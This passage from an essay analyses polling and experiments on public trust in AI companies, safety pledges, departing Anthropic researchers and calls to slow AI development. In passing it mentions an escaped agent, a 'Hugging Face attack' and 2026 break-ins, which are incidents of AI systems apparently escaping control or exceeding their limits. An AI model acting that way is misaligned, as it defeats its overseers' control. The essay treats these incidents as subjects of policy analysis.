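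In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) separately measured perceived risk from AI, trust in AI companies and support for slowing AI down, using a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. Among otherwise similar people, those who saw one standard deviation more risk in AI were 0.49 standard deviations more supportive of slowing it down, while those with one standard deviation more trust in AI companies were 0.14 standard deviations less supportive. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.

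If these associations are causal, a warning that raised someone's fear by half a standard deviation and lowered their trust in AI companies by the same amount would increase their support for a slowdown by about 0.32 standard deviations. Only 0.07 of that would come from the lost trust. A company that wanted to prevent a law would therefore gain more by convincing people that AI is safe than by winning their trust, but warnings of catastrophe make AI seem more dangerous. A single survey can't establish cause, though, and some people may distrust the companies because they already fear AI.

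Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They found no significant link between trust in technology firms and agreement that "AI requires regulation". They also asked people to choose between two invented regulatory proposals with randomly varied features. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety ahead of innovation, but only about 3 points more likely if it gave authority to governments instead of companies. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese preferred government authority, while Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation.

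People rated even the less popular options above the middle of the scale, so they may accept self-regulation if they think it will keep them safe. This fits Malhotra, Monin and Tomz's finding that modest voluntary programmes can reduce demand for stricter rules.

### Polls before and after September 2026

AI companies began the autumn with little public trust. In August, CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. About 76 percent did not trust Amodei, compared with around 70 percent for Altman and for Zuckerberg, according to Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names*. Amodei's decision to hold back Mythos that spring had evidently not made him the most trusted of them. But the figures for Nadella add up to 100 percent, which suggests that the poll had no "don't know" option. Many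 respondents may have answered no because they had never heard of Amodei.

Many Americans also distrust the companies' motives. In a CBS News (2026) poll of 2,064 adults in May, large majorities thought AI companies promoted AI to gain power and to replace workers. Two thirds also doubted that government policy would ensure that AI is used appropriately, so people who distrust the companies do not necessarily trust the government.

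In Britain, 59 percent of people have an unfavourable view of AI companies, compared with 52 percent for arms manufacturers, according to TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. Daily AI users are the only group with more favourable than unfavourable opinions. Yet in an American poll for Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), 78 percent of daily users supported a pause or slowdown, compared with 72 percent of the public as a whole.

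Some pollsters have repeated the same question, so their results can be compared over time. The figures below come from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| What Americans said | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| They trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | 31% in 2025 | 27% in 2026 |
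| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives (Quinnipiac) | 44% in 2025 | 55% in March 2026 |
| They want more regulation of AI (Navigator) | 60% in December 2025 | 66% in October 2026 |

Trust fell while fear and support for regulation rose, which is consistent with company warnings having the effect described above. But worries about jobs could produce the same pattern, and 79 percent of Gallup's respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Gallup also asked about businesses in general, most of which use AI but do not develop it.

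Only the Navigator comparison includes a poll taken after Amodei's first essay. If each of its surveys had about 1,000 respondents, sampling error on the change would be about 4 points, so the 6-point rise is probably real. But the surveys were ten months apart, and the Hugging Face attack came between them, so these figures can't show how the essay affected public opinion.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) comes closest to capturing the immediate reaction, because YouGov interviewed its 2,051 respondents between 16 and 18 September, within a week of the essay. Respondents tended to doubt that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly on their own, and more wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it. Very few wanted to stop AI altogether. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll in which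 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". Distrust of large technology companies still crossed party lines just before the November election, according to *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026).

These attitudes date back to at least 2023. The advocacy group Public Citizen cites a poll from August of that year, a month after the first White House commitments, in which 82 percent of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves and 72 percent preferred to slow AI down. Three years later, Just Capital also found 72 percent support for a pause or slowdown, though it described the purpose as evaluating each model more carefully, which makes the idea more attractive. The polls' wording differs too much to measure a trend, but there is no sign that three years of voluntary commitments satisfied the public.

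### Whether talk of catastrophe hides present harms

Some critics think warnings about extinction help AI companies by drawing attention away from harms that their products already cause. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A legislature with time for only one AI bill, for example, may choose one about rogue superintelligence over one about biased hiring software.

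The philosopher Huw Price asks in reply why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, and there is evidence that they do. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the objection premise by premise and finds it largely unsupported, because attention to present harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside talk of extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi in which people who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms.

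Polls suggest that present harms are still the public's main concern. In October 2026, 65 percent of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs and 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. When Just Capital asked supporters of a pause what companies should work on during it, 21 percent chose data privacy and security, about as many as chose safety and loss of control.

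However, the experiment tested individuals, and the objection is stronger when it concerns institutions. Legislators, funders and regulators have to divide limited time and money, and Hoes and Gilardi didn't test how they do it. Colorado weakened its law on AI in decisions such as hiring a few months after California and New York passed laws about catastrophic risk. That fits the objection, though the lawsuits against Colorado's law could also explain it.

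Extinction warnings may also be less politically useful than either side assumes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that the prominent warnings of 2023 increased public interest in AI regulation. The break-ins of 2026 gave people a more concrete reason to care about it.

### Experiments on company pledges

Few experiments have directly tested how people react to AI companies' safety pledges. In Just Capital's survey, 51 percent of Americans said a pause would increase their trust in AI companies, but only 18 percent said it would do so "a lot". They were predicting their reaction to a hypothetical pause. Even among those who opposed a pause, 31 percent said it would increase their trust, which suggests that some were just being polite. The sample of 1,000 was also not random.

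In *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026), 635 Chinese adults received messages about AI risks from one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies. The experiment measured trust in AI and fear of it, so it could show whether a warning has a different effect when it comes from a company rather than a scientist. The published description of the data gives no results. With about 106 people per source, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

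A related experiment, *AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025), tested how 401 participants reacted to false claims about whether a company uses AI. They judged a company more harshly if it falsely denied using AI than if it honestly said it did not. False boasts about using AI had no effect. If people react to safety claims in the same way, they will punish a company for hiding a danger but not for exaggerating its precautions. That is a big assumption, because a false safety claim can get people hurt.

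*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) describes "ethics-washing", in which a company uses ethics to improve its reputation without letting it limit what the company does. In *The Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility Activities on Companies With Bad Reputations* (2006), Yeosun Yoon, Zeynep Gürhan-Canli and Norbert Schwarz found that good works improved a company's image when people thought its motives were sincere, made no difference when they were unsure, and damaged it when they thought the motives were insincere.

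The damage was most likely when the cause was closely related to the company's business and people heard about it from the company. A company could avoid the damage by spending more on the cause than on advertising it. An AI company that announces its own safety work is therefore at higher risk. The result suggests that Anthropic should let somebody else describe its training delay and be able to show that the delay cost more than the publicity was worth.

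Breaking a pledge may be worse than never making one. Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz found in *Corporate Hypocrisy* (2009) that people thought a company more hypocritical when it made a high-minded statement and then acted against it than when it made the statement afterwards. Anthropic followed the more damaging order when it pledged to pause and later abandoned the pledge.

### What departing employees said

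Employees can compare a company's promises with its daily work. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He also said the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt", according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

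Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (become his to keep). Someone who cared mainly about money would have waited, so his resignation was a costly signal of the kind Spence described, though four months is a short time to judge a company.

He criticized Anthropic's strategy more than its safety work. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, though he expected the pressure to do so to grow. In an interview relayed by Reporter.gr, he said he found its safety efforts sincere but no longer believed that any company could develop such powerful AI responsibly without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown. In the thread reproduced in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed the danger. He thought people at Anthropic understood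 it but raced anyway because they believed nobody else would be responsible. His praise for Anthropic's safety work is especially credible because it weakens his case against the company.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). His admission is also good evidence, because he is a senior employee and it could only embarrass his employer.

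Joe Benton published *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) on 11 September, about two weeks after he left. He argues that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety, and he thinks it was partly luck that Anthropic had no incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. He wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report accidents and near misses, and let outsiders check their safety frameworks against minimum standards. He was about to join METR, which does such checks.

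Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research and left earlier, was more critical of the company's culture. He wrote in February that he had repeatedly seen, including in himself, "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*.

Neither the people who resign nor those who stay are a fair sample, since those who resign are more likely to be unhappy and those who stay may have shares to protect. But Coxon and Benton agree that sincere safety work is not enough while the companies race. Their agreement supports the prudence reading of Anthropic's motives and explains why good motives have not reassured them.

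### The safety community's break with Anthropic

Many people who study AI risk outside the companies once considered Anthropic an ally. In November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Nolan reports that days later, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Coxon spoke at the protest.

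Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days partly in response to this criticism, and he again defended the race to the top. Because he offered to slow recursive self-improvement and the protesters wanted to prohibit it, Anthropic could keep every promise in his essay without satisfying them.

These critics follow the details closely enough to notice that Anthropic's own trial lasts only 14 days. Most voters will hear only that the company delayed a model, if they hear anything. The same announcement can therefore reassure the public while disappointing the people best able to judge it, which is what a company trying to forestall a law would want.

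### Which acts earn trust

Disclosure is popular in principle. Three quarters of the Americans in the Quinnipiac poll thought businesses and the government were doing too little to regulate AI or be open about it. But a company that discloses an escaped agent gives people a reason to fear its products, so disclosure may lower trust at first. Benton thinks the public will never demand restraint while it can't see what happens inside the companies, which is a reason for disclosure that doesn't depend on trust.

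Outside access has more support as a way to earn trust. Navigator found that Americans most trusted independent experts outside government and industry to regulate AI. They agreed less when Just Capital asked who should monitor AI safety. Twenty-three percent chose a federal agency like the one that approves medicines, 18 percent chose a coalition of AI companies, and 20 percent were not sure.

People should also trust a company more when they can see what it loses by delaying, just as Coxon's lost shares made his warning more credible. But neither Just Capital nor anyone else cited here has tested this.

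The most suggestive evidence comes from nuclear power. For *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic asked students how 45 imaginary news events would change their trust in the managers of a nuclear plant. Bad news reduced trust much more than good news increased it. The only good news that substantially increased trust was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down. Amodei's September offer did not give embedded evaluators comparable power to stop a training run.
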